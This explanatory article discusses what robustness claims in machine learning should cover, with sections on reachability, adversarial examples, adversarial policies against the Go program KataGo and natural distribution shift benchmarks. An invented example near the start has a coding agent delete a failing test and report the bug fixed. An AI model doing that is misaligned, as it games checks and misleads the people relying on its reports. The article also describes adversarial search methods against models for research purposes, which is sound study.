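# What robustness claims should cover: situations the world can produce and inputs found by search

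## Robustness claims and the inputs they cover

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. A system that scores well in the laboratory can still fail in use when the lighting in a clinic changes, a customer writes in slang, or somebody tampers with a file. Developers, regulators and researchers do not agree on which inputs the term "robust" should cover. Some failures arise in ordinary use, while others are found only when a person or a program searches for an input that will break the system. It can be hard to tell whether such an input would ever have occurred without the search.

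### A coding agent and an odd string

Suppose a software company wants to use a coding agent, an AI system that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs tests until it has a fix. The company tries the agent on 500 bugs that its own engineers fixed over the past two years, and the agent fixes all 500. An engineer then writes a program that puts random strings into comments in the code, reruns the agent and keeps any string that makes it fail. After several thousand runs, the program finds a jumble of punctuation and word fragments, about forty characters long, that makes the agent delete the test that exposed the bug and report the bug as fixed. No employee has ever typed anything like this string. Does the failure count against the claim "this agent is robust"?

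The company is invented, but odd strings do break language models. These models read text in chunks called tokens, and *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes "glitch tokens" that cause erroneous behaviour, along with several search tools that find them automatically. Odd strings also break ordinary software. Programmers knew as early as the 1950s that random input was a good way to test a program, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The practice is now called fuzz testing, a name that comes from a later study of the UNIX operating system. Line noise during remote logins had already been producing strings that crashed programs, so the researchers fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities.

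In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) fuzz tested ten standard Linux utilities and new versions of them that coding agents had written from the manuals under human supervision. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the established human-written versions and 5 in the agents' versions. One failure appeared in both versions of the text-search tool grep. When a search pattern contains a long row of plus signs, each sign doubles the memory that a shared library uses, so 27 of them can take more than 100 gigabytes. The GNU C library's policy classes this kind of failure as a bug but not as a security vulnerability, so under that policy the pattern counts against a claim that the software is reliable but not against a claim that it is secure.

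The same study gives reason for caution about the 500 out of 500. The agents' version of make, a tool that assembles large programs from their source code, passed every test the agents had written and more than 20 rounds of audit, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The team learned this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. Tests taken from past work have a further weakness because a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a leading benchmark of past repairs as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one.

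### The four parts of a robustness claim

"This agent is robust" is too vague for anyone to check. A robustness claim that people can check has four parts: the system, the property it should keep, the set of inputs over which it should keep it, and a quantifier, which is "on average", "with at least this probability" or "for every input". Leave the system and the property of the invented case alone (this agent, repairing the fault without deleting tests) and vary the other two:

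| Set of inputs | Quantifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 past faults | Every input | True |
| The faults the company will meet next year | At most 1 failure in 100 | Supported, if next year's work resembles the past |
| The 500 faults, with a random string in one comment | At least 99% repaired on average | Supported by several thousand runs |
| The 500 faults, with a random string in one comment | Every input | False |

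The odd string refutes only the claim in the last row.

Philosophers of science arrived at a similar form. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable; a modifier, which changes; a domain, meaning the changes under consideration; and a tolerance. In their notation, the target T is robust to the modifier M over the domain D with tolerance α if

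d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for all m in D,

where d measures how far the target has moved and "do" means that somebody sets the modifier to m. For the company, T could be the agent's repair rate, M the wording of the code, D the rewordings it cares about, and α the drop it will put up with. The formula fixes the quantifier at "for all", and averages can enter only through the choice of target. That is a good reason to give the quantifier a place of its own, since so many disputes turn on it.

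An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model open files and run commands. A robustness claim about an agent should name both, because the effect of each on robustness depends on the other. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models in two scaffolds on code that they had reworded without changing its behaviour. The model Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust in one scaffold and the most brittle in the other, so a claim that the model is robust could be true or false depending on the scaffold.

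The property a robustness claim should cover also depends on how the system is used. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" and compare a children's video filter with a shoplifting detector. Accuracy alone would not describe what either system needs, since the filter may hide some harmless videos as long as it lets no harmful ones through, and a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

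### Changing only the set

In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a controlled experiment on the third part. Their main agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working in the coding tool Codex, had to find a known security flaw in a program and prove it with an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers rewrote the code while keeping the agent, the task and the averaging the same, and used each program's own tests to check that its functions and its flaw survived. The agent succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code, 49.7% after artificial rewrites of the kind used in earlier robustness tests, and 36.8% after rewrites modelled on changes that developers had made in real projects. In one networking library, the agent succeeded on the original code but failed after a developer's routine cleanup moved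 a few lines into a separate function.

The study used only tasks that the same model had already solved in their original form. This inflates the model's results on the original code and probably exaggerates the drop after rewriting. It does much less to explain why the natural rewrites hurt performance more than the artificial ones. A claim restricted to realistic inputs was harder to meet here, though people often assume it is easier.

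Mahmud and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a different task. They took 54 past issues from two benchmarks and applied 14 kinds of rewording at random places. Some were natural and others deliberately strange, such as dead code containing words from the fault report. For each issue, they ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 variants. The repair rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and significantly in the statistical sense in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Contamination may account for some of the fall, since rewording also makes memorised code harder to recognise. The team chose not to steer the rewording towards failures, so its figures are a lower bound on the damage that a search learning from each failure could do.

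### Changing only the quantifier

The same runs can give very different results depending on the fourth part. For example, an agent might be tested on 100 faults, with 1,000 reworded versions of the code for each, and fail on exactly one version per fault. Its average failure rate over the 100,000 runs is 0.1%. It loses no faults if a fault counts as lost only when the agent fails on more than 1% of the versions, but it loses all 100 if a single failure is enough.

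Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare these three standards for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and argue for the middle one. Training against the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary images and can require far more data, and they think these drawbacks come mostly from rare inputs in tiny regions around each image. But an input is rare only relative to some way of drawing inputs, which a person has to choose. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that in random testing generally, even randomly generated disturbances come from a domain that people defined. An attacker does not draw from that domain at random and may aim for a region that uniform noise almost never hits.

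Robustness claims about "every input" also have a logical problem. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a classifier of handwritten digits and the demand that whenever it reads a realistic image as a 2, it should also read every image within some fixed small distance as a 2. If a series of realistic images runs from one the classifier reads as a 2 to one it reads as something else, with each image within that distance of the one before, the demand leads to a contradiction. The classifier must read the second image as a 2, then the third, and so on to the last, which it reads as something else. If such a series connects any two realistic images, only a classifier that gives the same verdict on all of them can meet the demand.

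The safe distance could instead vary from image to image, but then almost any neural network passes, because the distance may shrink below what a computer can represent. Hornischer considers a probabilistic standard the more promising start. A requirement that uses "always" with a fixed margin can be met only over a set of inputs with gaps in it, where no chain of small changes leads from one correct answer to a different one.

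### Some terms

A policy is a system that maps what it observes to outputs or actions. The coding agent and the software that steers a driverless car are both policies. A reward model is trained to take an output, such as an answer or a repair, and return a number estimating how highly people would rate it. Developers usually train it on data in which people chose the better of two outputs.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, a reward model or an automatic test scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the policy produces whatever scores well, which may not be what people wanted.

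Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives later. The shift is natural when nobody edits inputs to cause errors. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing eye disease that, during training, had matched certified specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light.

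An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, adding faint noise to a picture of a harmless mole can make a model report a malignant tumour with high confidence. Adversarial examples are one kind of constructed input, which is any input chosen because it makes a system fail, whether or not the world could produce it. The forty-character string is also a constructed input, even though the program found it just by guessing.

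### Two positions on the set

The first position is that a robustness claim should cover only plausible situations, meaning those with more than some stated probability of arising in use. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, defends a version of it by comparison with people. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know a zebra when they see one, even though someone could disguise mules as zebras, because that trick is a remote possibility in their circumstances. By the same reasoning, an attack on a model matters only if the model's surroundings make it likely. If they do, the owner can harden the model or keep attackers away from its inputs. Vandenburgh allows an exception for places like social media, where nobody can secure the inputs and the adversaries are skilled.

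The second position is that the claim should also cover inputs found by random or adversarial search. This position has a long history in engineering. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) draws on an older definition of robustness as correct functioning "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Defenders of this position can argue that nobody has a list of all the plausible situations, so testers who wait for failures to occur in the world will learn of some too late. They can add that a strange failure may have the same cause as ordinary ones. For example, Mahmud and colleagues worry that if superficial changes alter coding agents' results, the models may be relying on surface patterns in code rather than on what the code does.

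The two positions agree on one crash that Shafique and colleagues found in human-written programs and can disagree on another. The file-transfer program tnftp crashed when a tab instead of the expected space separated two parts of a command. Fuzzing found that input, but any user could type it, so the crash counts as a robustness failure under both positions. The command shell dash crashed on an instruction to read a block of text whose end-marker contained a second instruction of the same kind. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that except to break a shell. This crash counts under the second position, but under the first only if someone hostile can reach the shell.

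Neither position determines whether a robustness claim must hold for every input in its set or only for a share of them. Hornischer's demand covers every realistic image but excludes arbitrary arrangements of pixels. A developer could also accept the widest possible set of inputs and promise success on 99% of it.

The answer can differ between kinds of system. A policy such as the coding agent meets whatever its users, their code and its own earlier actions put in front of it. Unless somebody attacks it, nothing in that process makes the particular strings on which it fails more likely to appear. A reward model is different, because reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. If the reward model overrates some bizarre kind of output and the policy happens to produce one, training makes such outputs more common. Training therefore searches for failures,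 as the engineer's program did, though nobody intends it to. An output that looks far-fetched when a tester constructs it may be one that a few more weeks of training would have reached. The strength of this argument depends on how strongly training optimises the score and on how the developers check the results. For a policy, the case for covering inputs found by search has to rest instead on attackers, very large numbers of uses, or the policy's own actions leading it somewhere unusual.

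## What makes a situation reachable

Limiting a robustness claim to plausible situations requires first defining which situations are possible. Informally, a situation is reachable if the rules of the environment, the people in it and the system's own actions can together produce it. Researchers have defined reachability precisely in at least four ways, and these definitions can classify the same input differently.

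The choice matters because the set of inputs enters directly into the formula for robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write down three versions of local robustness, which means robustness around one given input v. If the inputs are unconstrained, a classifier κ is robust at v when

κ(x) = κ(v) for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε,

so it must give the same class to everything within distance ε of v. If the inputs are constrained, this has to hold only for those x that also satisfy ξ(x), a condition expressing the rules of the domain. If the inputs come from a distribution, the classes have to agree with some stated confidence for inputs sampled from it, which changes the quantifier as well as the set.

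According to Izza and Marques-Silva, tools that prove robustness by automated reasoning assume that inputs are unconstrained, while methods that rely on sampling assume a distribution of inputs. A robustness proof can therefore fail because of an input that could never occur, and a classifier can pass a sampling test even though it fails on some inputs that could occur.

### Inputs with some probability in use

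The most natural definition is that an input is reachable if it has non-zero probability under the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. For continuous quantities, every exact value has probability zero, so an input instead counts as reachable if every region around it, however small, has positive probability.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses this idea to sort adversarial examples. Pictures of letters fill only a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays. The paper treats that part as a manifold, a surface on which a few quantities such as font, size and rotation determine all the pixels. An altered picture is on-manifold if it stays on the surface and off-manifold otherwise. In EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every picture,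 so an attack that changes one of them produces a picture with zero probability under the data distribution.

To measure how far attacks leave the manifold, the team built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Then they ran a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest picture their program could have generated from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original picture, which means the attack had moved the picture in a direction nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

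The team also searched on the manifold, by changing the underlying quantities instead of the pixels. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a picture x̃ that the classifier f gets wrong, f(x̃) ≠ y, although y is still the most probable true label:

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Such examples were much harder to find, but they existed. One was a handwritten 8 that had lost its tail. As the training set grew from 250 pictures towards 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell roughly in line with the ordinary error rate. Pixel attacks succeeded almost as often as before unless the team also trained on adversarial examples.

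Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold failures are ordinary generalisation errors. If so, a developer can reduce them by collecting more data, whereas off-manifold failures need a different remedy. The evidence is strongest for the artificial letters. For real datasets, the team had to approximate the manifold with a generative model, and most of the on-manifold faces they obtained were not very realistic.

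Defining reachable situations as those with non-zero probability has two weaknesses. First, the answer depends on which distribution one uses. The noisy letters have zero probability among scans of handwriting, but if a website lets anyone upload a picture, an attacker can send one, and the deployment distribution then includes it. Second, the definition can admit too much. If an engineer models the noise in a camera's sensor with a normal distribution, whose tails never reach zero, every possible array of pixels has positive probability and so counts as reachable. A probability threshold, which separates plausible situations from merely reachable ones, avoids this second problem but requires estimating very small probabilities.

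### Inputs that break no rule of the domain

Constraints offer a way to do without probabilities. Many classifiers read a feature vector, a list of numbers describing an object such as a web page or a network connection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the feasible inputs as

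X_Ω = {x ∈ X : x satisfies every constraint ω in Ω},

where X contains all feature vectors and Ω contains the constraints of the domain. For example, TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data over a network, and TCP uses flags to manage a connection while UDP has none. A record that lists UDP as the protocol and also has TCP flags describes nothing that could happen.

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tested how many adversarial examples such a definition rules out, using one dataset of network intrusions and one of phishing websites. They began with a long list of candidate constraints and deleted every one that a real record broke, which left 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing. They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the features in whatever direction increases the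 model's error. Up to 82% of the resulting examples broke at least one rule. Using a solver to project these examples back into the permitted set restored 34% of the phishing model's accuracy.

These figures probably overstate the protection. The solver could change only a fifth of the features, and the researchers counted every example it failed to repair as correctly classified. It failed on about 40% of the PGD examples in the phishing data, and a better solver might have repaired some of them. PGD also ignores the rules. The team designed another attack that changes one feature at a time, and after ten steps at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair almost all of them. So the 82% depends on the choice of attack as well as the domain.

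The learned rules can also be too strict, because a combination that has not occurred so far may still be possible. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of the test records for network traffic and 0.45% of those for phishing broke them, although all were real. Being too strict is the more dangerous error for a robustness claim, because the claim then leaves out situations that the system will meet.

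Dyrmishi and colleagues qualify their definition by saying that everything in X_Ω can occur in reality when Ω captures the constraints of the domain exactly. Capturing them exactly may be achievable for a network protocol with a written specification. It is much harder for source code comments, because almost any string is allowed and the definition gives no way to distinguish strings that people write from strings that nobody would.

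### Inputs that correspond to a real object

Another approach starts with objects and derives features from them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish the problem space Z, which contains objects such as apps and documents, from the feature space X. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector φ(z). On this approach, an input x is reachable if somebody can obtain an object z with φ(z) = x.

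An attack in the feature space picks a change δ and hands the vector x + δ to the classifier. Usually there is no way to run φ backwards, so nobody knows whether any object has that vector. An attack in the problem space applies a series of changes T to the object itself. If T adds code to an app in order to produce one feature, it must also add whatever that code depends on, and the classifier receives

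φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for these "side-effect features". They may help the attacker or get in the way.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints:

- the changes that the attacker can make;
- what the object must still do afterwards;
- whether it looks genuine to a person who inspects it;
- which automatic processing it must survive, such as the removal of unused code.

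They prove that an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on its features exists under the corresponding feature constraints. If such a feature attack exists and the attacker can make every permitted feature change by changing the object, then an attack on the object must exist. Digital images meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software generally does not.

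Restricting attacks to real objects still leaves many failures. Researchers used a dataset of 170,000 Android apps to build a program that transplants working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to make. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as much computing time per example as unrealistic ones.

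Only some of the four constraints affect reachability. A phone can still receive an app that looks odd or no longer does anything malicious. Preprocessing matters because a filter may remove or rewrite an object before it reaches the classifier. Reachability therefore depends on where the system begins. An image of a letter with a few altered background pixels is reachable for a service that accepts uploaded files, but for a machine that scans paper, it is reachable only if ink, paper and the scanner can produce it.

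### States that a policy can get to

The definitions so far leave out the effect of a policy's earlier actions on its inputs. Reinforcement learning researchers model this effect with a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an equivalent definition that uses a sequence of actions instead of a policy.

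In one of their test environments, Weltevrede and colleagues have an agent walk to a goal in a grid of four rooms. The doorways and the goal stay fixed during each episode. An agent trained on a few layouts can reach any accessible square in them, but it can never walk into a layout with different doorways. Such a layout is unreachable in training, and the agent may meet it in use. A robustness claim therefore has to apply the definition of reachable to the environment where the agent will be used.

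"Some policy" is also too generous when the claim concerns one particular system. Let P(s | π, σ) be the probability that state s occurs when the system follows policy π and everybody else follows σ. There are then three sets to choose from, each containing the next:

- **Allowed by the rules:** P(s | π′, σ′) > 0 for some π′ and some σ′.
- **Reachable for this system:** P(s | π, σ′) > 0 for some σ′.
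- **Reachable in its usual company:** P(s | π, σ) > 0.

The middle set fits the informal definition best, because it keeps the system's behaviour fixed and lets other people do whatever they can. This set changes whenever the developers retrain the system, for instance when they train it to score well with a reward model.

### Superhuman Go programs and legal moves

The board game Go shows how much these sets can differ. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The strongest publicly available program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

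In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its first strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it.

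The team then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when one move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo don't come from general skill at Go.

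Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Losing rings must have been extremely rare in games against KataGo's usual opponents, but an opponent who aims for one can produce it in most games.

That opponent can also be a person. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a program, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

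Wang and colleagues discuss another team's attack, which made KataGo play badly at low levels of search by adding two stones to the board. But KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the edited record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The position is legal, but an opponent has no way to make KataGo play into it. Anyone who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

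KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, but it did not work for long against new adversaries. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others: alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and replacing KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer.

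| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | Games won by a newly trained adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same with positions from newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
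| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All the adversaries in the table used some variant of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

The defences did increase the computation needed to train a winning adversary, which Tseng and colleagues count as part of robustness. They also ask whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would not make, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. One new adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender. It won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender had 4,096. The losing positions were reachable at both levels, but this adversary could rarely bring them about against the deeper search.

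*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In a test built on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, it reduced the success rate of the existing ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy and that newly trained attackers beat every defence in the study, so the new network's robustness should be judged against an adversary trained to attack it.

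Researchers have since applied the same kind of search to chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes adversaries that play only legal moves and try to make a model trained on move sequences reply with an illegal one. One adversary looks for failures, rare or not, by picking the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another, taken from earlier work, looks for rare situations by picking the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

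### Reachable and constructed inputs

Whether an input is reachable and how somebody first came across it are separate questions, and together they give four combinations:

| | First met in use | First found by search |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | The badly lit eye photographs from clinics in Thailand | The ring of stones that KataGo loses |
| **Not reachable** | Impossible, since whatever occurs in use is reachable | A traffic record that combines UDP with TCP flags |

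Both inputs in the right-hand column are constructed, but only one is unreachable, so a constructed input can be reachable. The impossible cell helps check a proposed definition of "reachable". The real network records that violated Sheatsley and colleagues' learned rules would fall in that cell, which means that the rules were too narrow.

Like the ring of stones, the coding agent's forty-character string is reachable, because anyone who can edit the company's code can paste it into a comment. Whether it is also plausible depends on who those people are, what they want and how much code the agent reads.

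## Natural distribution shift benchmarks

Testing a system on inputs that have already occurred avoids arguments over which situations are plausible. A natural distribution shift benchmark pairs a test set that resembles the training data with a second set of unedited inputs that differs from it. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second measures the effect of the shift. Many of these benchmarks test image classifiers and are based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

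### How researchers build them

The simplest method is to collect the test set again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues took new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, from a similar range of upload dates. They gave crowdworkers the original labelling instructions and drew 10,000 images from those that passed this check. On the new set, ImageNetV2, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

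Random sampling error is only about one point for a set of this size, too little to explain the drop. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If a decade of tuning against the same test set had fitted the models to its particular images, newer models should have gained little on fresh ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost regained their original accuracy. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that puts the drop below 3.6 points, so much of the measured drop may come from how Recht and colleagues selected images.

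Other benchmarks change the conditions on purpose. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected pictures of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model could not recognize an object by its usual surroundings. Models performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets from fields where conditions change in practice. They describe the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or countries:

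P = Σ q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of data in domain d and q_d is that domain's share. A shift is a change in the shares. In some of the datasets, the test domains are entirely new. For example, a tumour detector learns from tissue slides from several hospitals and then receives slides from another. In others, the domains stay the same and the worst one counts. One model that identified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Another dataset tests code completion on unfamiliar software repositories, which is close to what the invented company's coding agent would face.

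Koh and colleagues included a dataset in *WILDS* only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. An appendix describes five shifts that did not, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment analysis of reviews by new Yelp users. *WILDS* therefore shows that ordinary shifts can substantially reduce performance, but not how often they do.

The smallest natural changes come from video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after it. Four annotators removed frames that did not look similar to the chosen one. The score uses the worst frame in each group:

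acc_pm-k = 1 − (1/N) Σ max L(f(b), y_i).

N is the number of groups, and L is 0 if the model f gives frame b its correct label y_i and 1 otherwise. The maximum is over the similar frames b in group i. If each group instead contained every image within a fixed distance of the chosen frame, the formula would be the standard measure of adversarial robustness.

Accuracy fell by a median of 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. The inputs are natural, but some of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts a whole group as wrong if the model fails on any input in it.

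### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by searching through real photographs. They downloaded pictures in 200 ImageNet categories and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They deleted every picture that either version got right or came close to getting right, limited how often the same confusion could recur, and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 were included in the final set. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the selection, got about 2% right.

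These photographs are unedited and show real scenes, so they are natural and reachable. They are also constructed inputs, since the team chose them because a model failed on them.

Any of these photographs that DenseNet-121 misclassifies refutes the claim that it classifies every clear photograph correctly. But the 2% is almost no guide to how often the model fails on photographs in general, because the team threw away nearly everything that was easy for a similar model. The 11% of dragonfly pictures that survived the filter is not a failure rate either, because some of them were probably mislabelled or unclear, and the filter also removed some pictures on which ResNet-50 narrowly failed.

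The filter also makes the results depend on ResNet-50. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet went with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The paper mentions a similar case in language, where the best model scored 59% on a filtered test of common sense when the test came out, and a new model reached 86% two months later. Filtering for one model's failures can therefore produce a test that is very hard for that generation of models but much easier for the next.

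### Effective robustness

Models that do better on an ordinary test set usually do better on a shifted one too. A new technique may therefore raise accuracy on shifted data just by making the model better overall. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. The team estimates it by fitting a line, on a transformed scale, to models trained without any special robustness technique.

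Their example compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second classifies more of the shifted images correctly, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5, so they call the first more robust. The example gives no baseline. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, can serve as one for illustration:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
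|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Second model | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

A company that expects only shifted images should still prefer the second model, since it makes fewer mistakes on them. A robustness claim has to establish whether a model is accurate enough for a given use, and effective robustness can't show this because it only compares the model with other models.

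A technique can even raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model f after the technique has changed it. They count a technique as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

### The 2020 comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the video frames. The rest were synthetic, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples.

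Robustness to the synthetic shifts carried over little or not at all to the natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Most robustness techniques did not help on the natural shifts.

Larger and more diverse training data helped most, but the gains were small and uneven. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on the shifts between datasets, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another model, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, had an effective robustness of −0.23. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The team also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second.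 More pictures raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gains.

Video frames were an exception to the lack of transfer. Adversarially trained models, which learn from examples altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as adversarial examples do from the originals. But relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 models, so adversarial training usually left them with lower accuracy on the worst frames. In Shankar and colleagues' results on the second set, for example, accuracy fell by 10.4 points for an adversarially trained model and 13.2 for a standard one, but the two ended up almost level, at 43.2% and 43.8%, because the adversarially trained model had started lower.

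Taori and colleagues also report one case where adversarial training helped on both measures. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

Synthetic tests also differ in how well they track robustness to natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and changes of lighting, and compared randomly assembled tests of six corruptions each. The average correlation with robustness on *ObjectNet* was 0.695 for tests that drew on two categories and 0.757 for tests that drew on all six. These figures are not comparable with Taori and colleagues' correlations, because Laugros and colleagues measured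 robustness as the plain drop in accuracy. They also left out adversarial attacks, so their result supports using a varied set of corruptions, but not adversarial tests, as a rough substitute for natural data.

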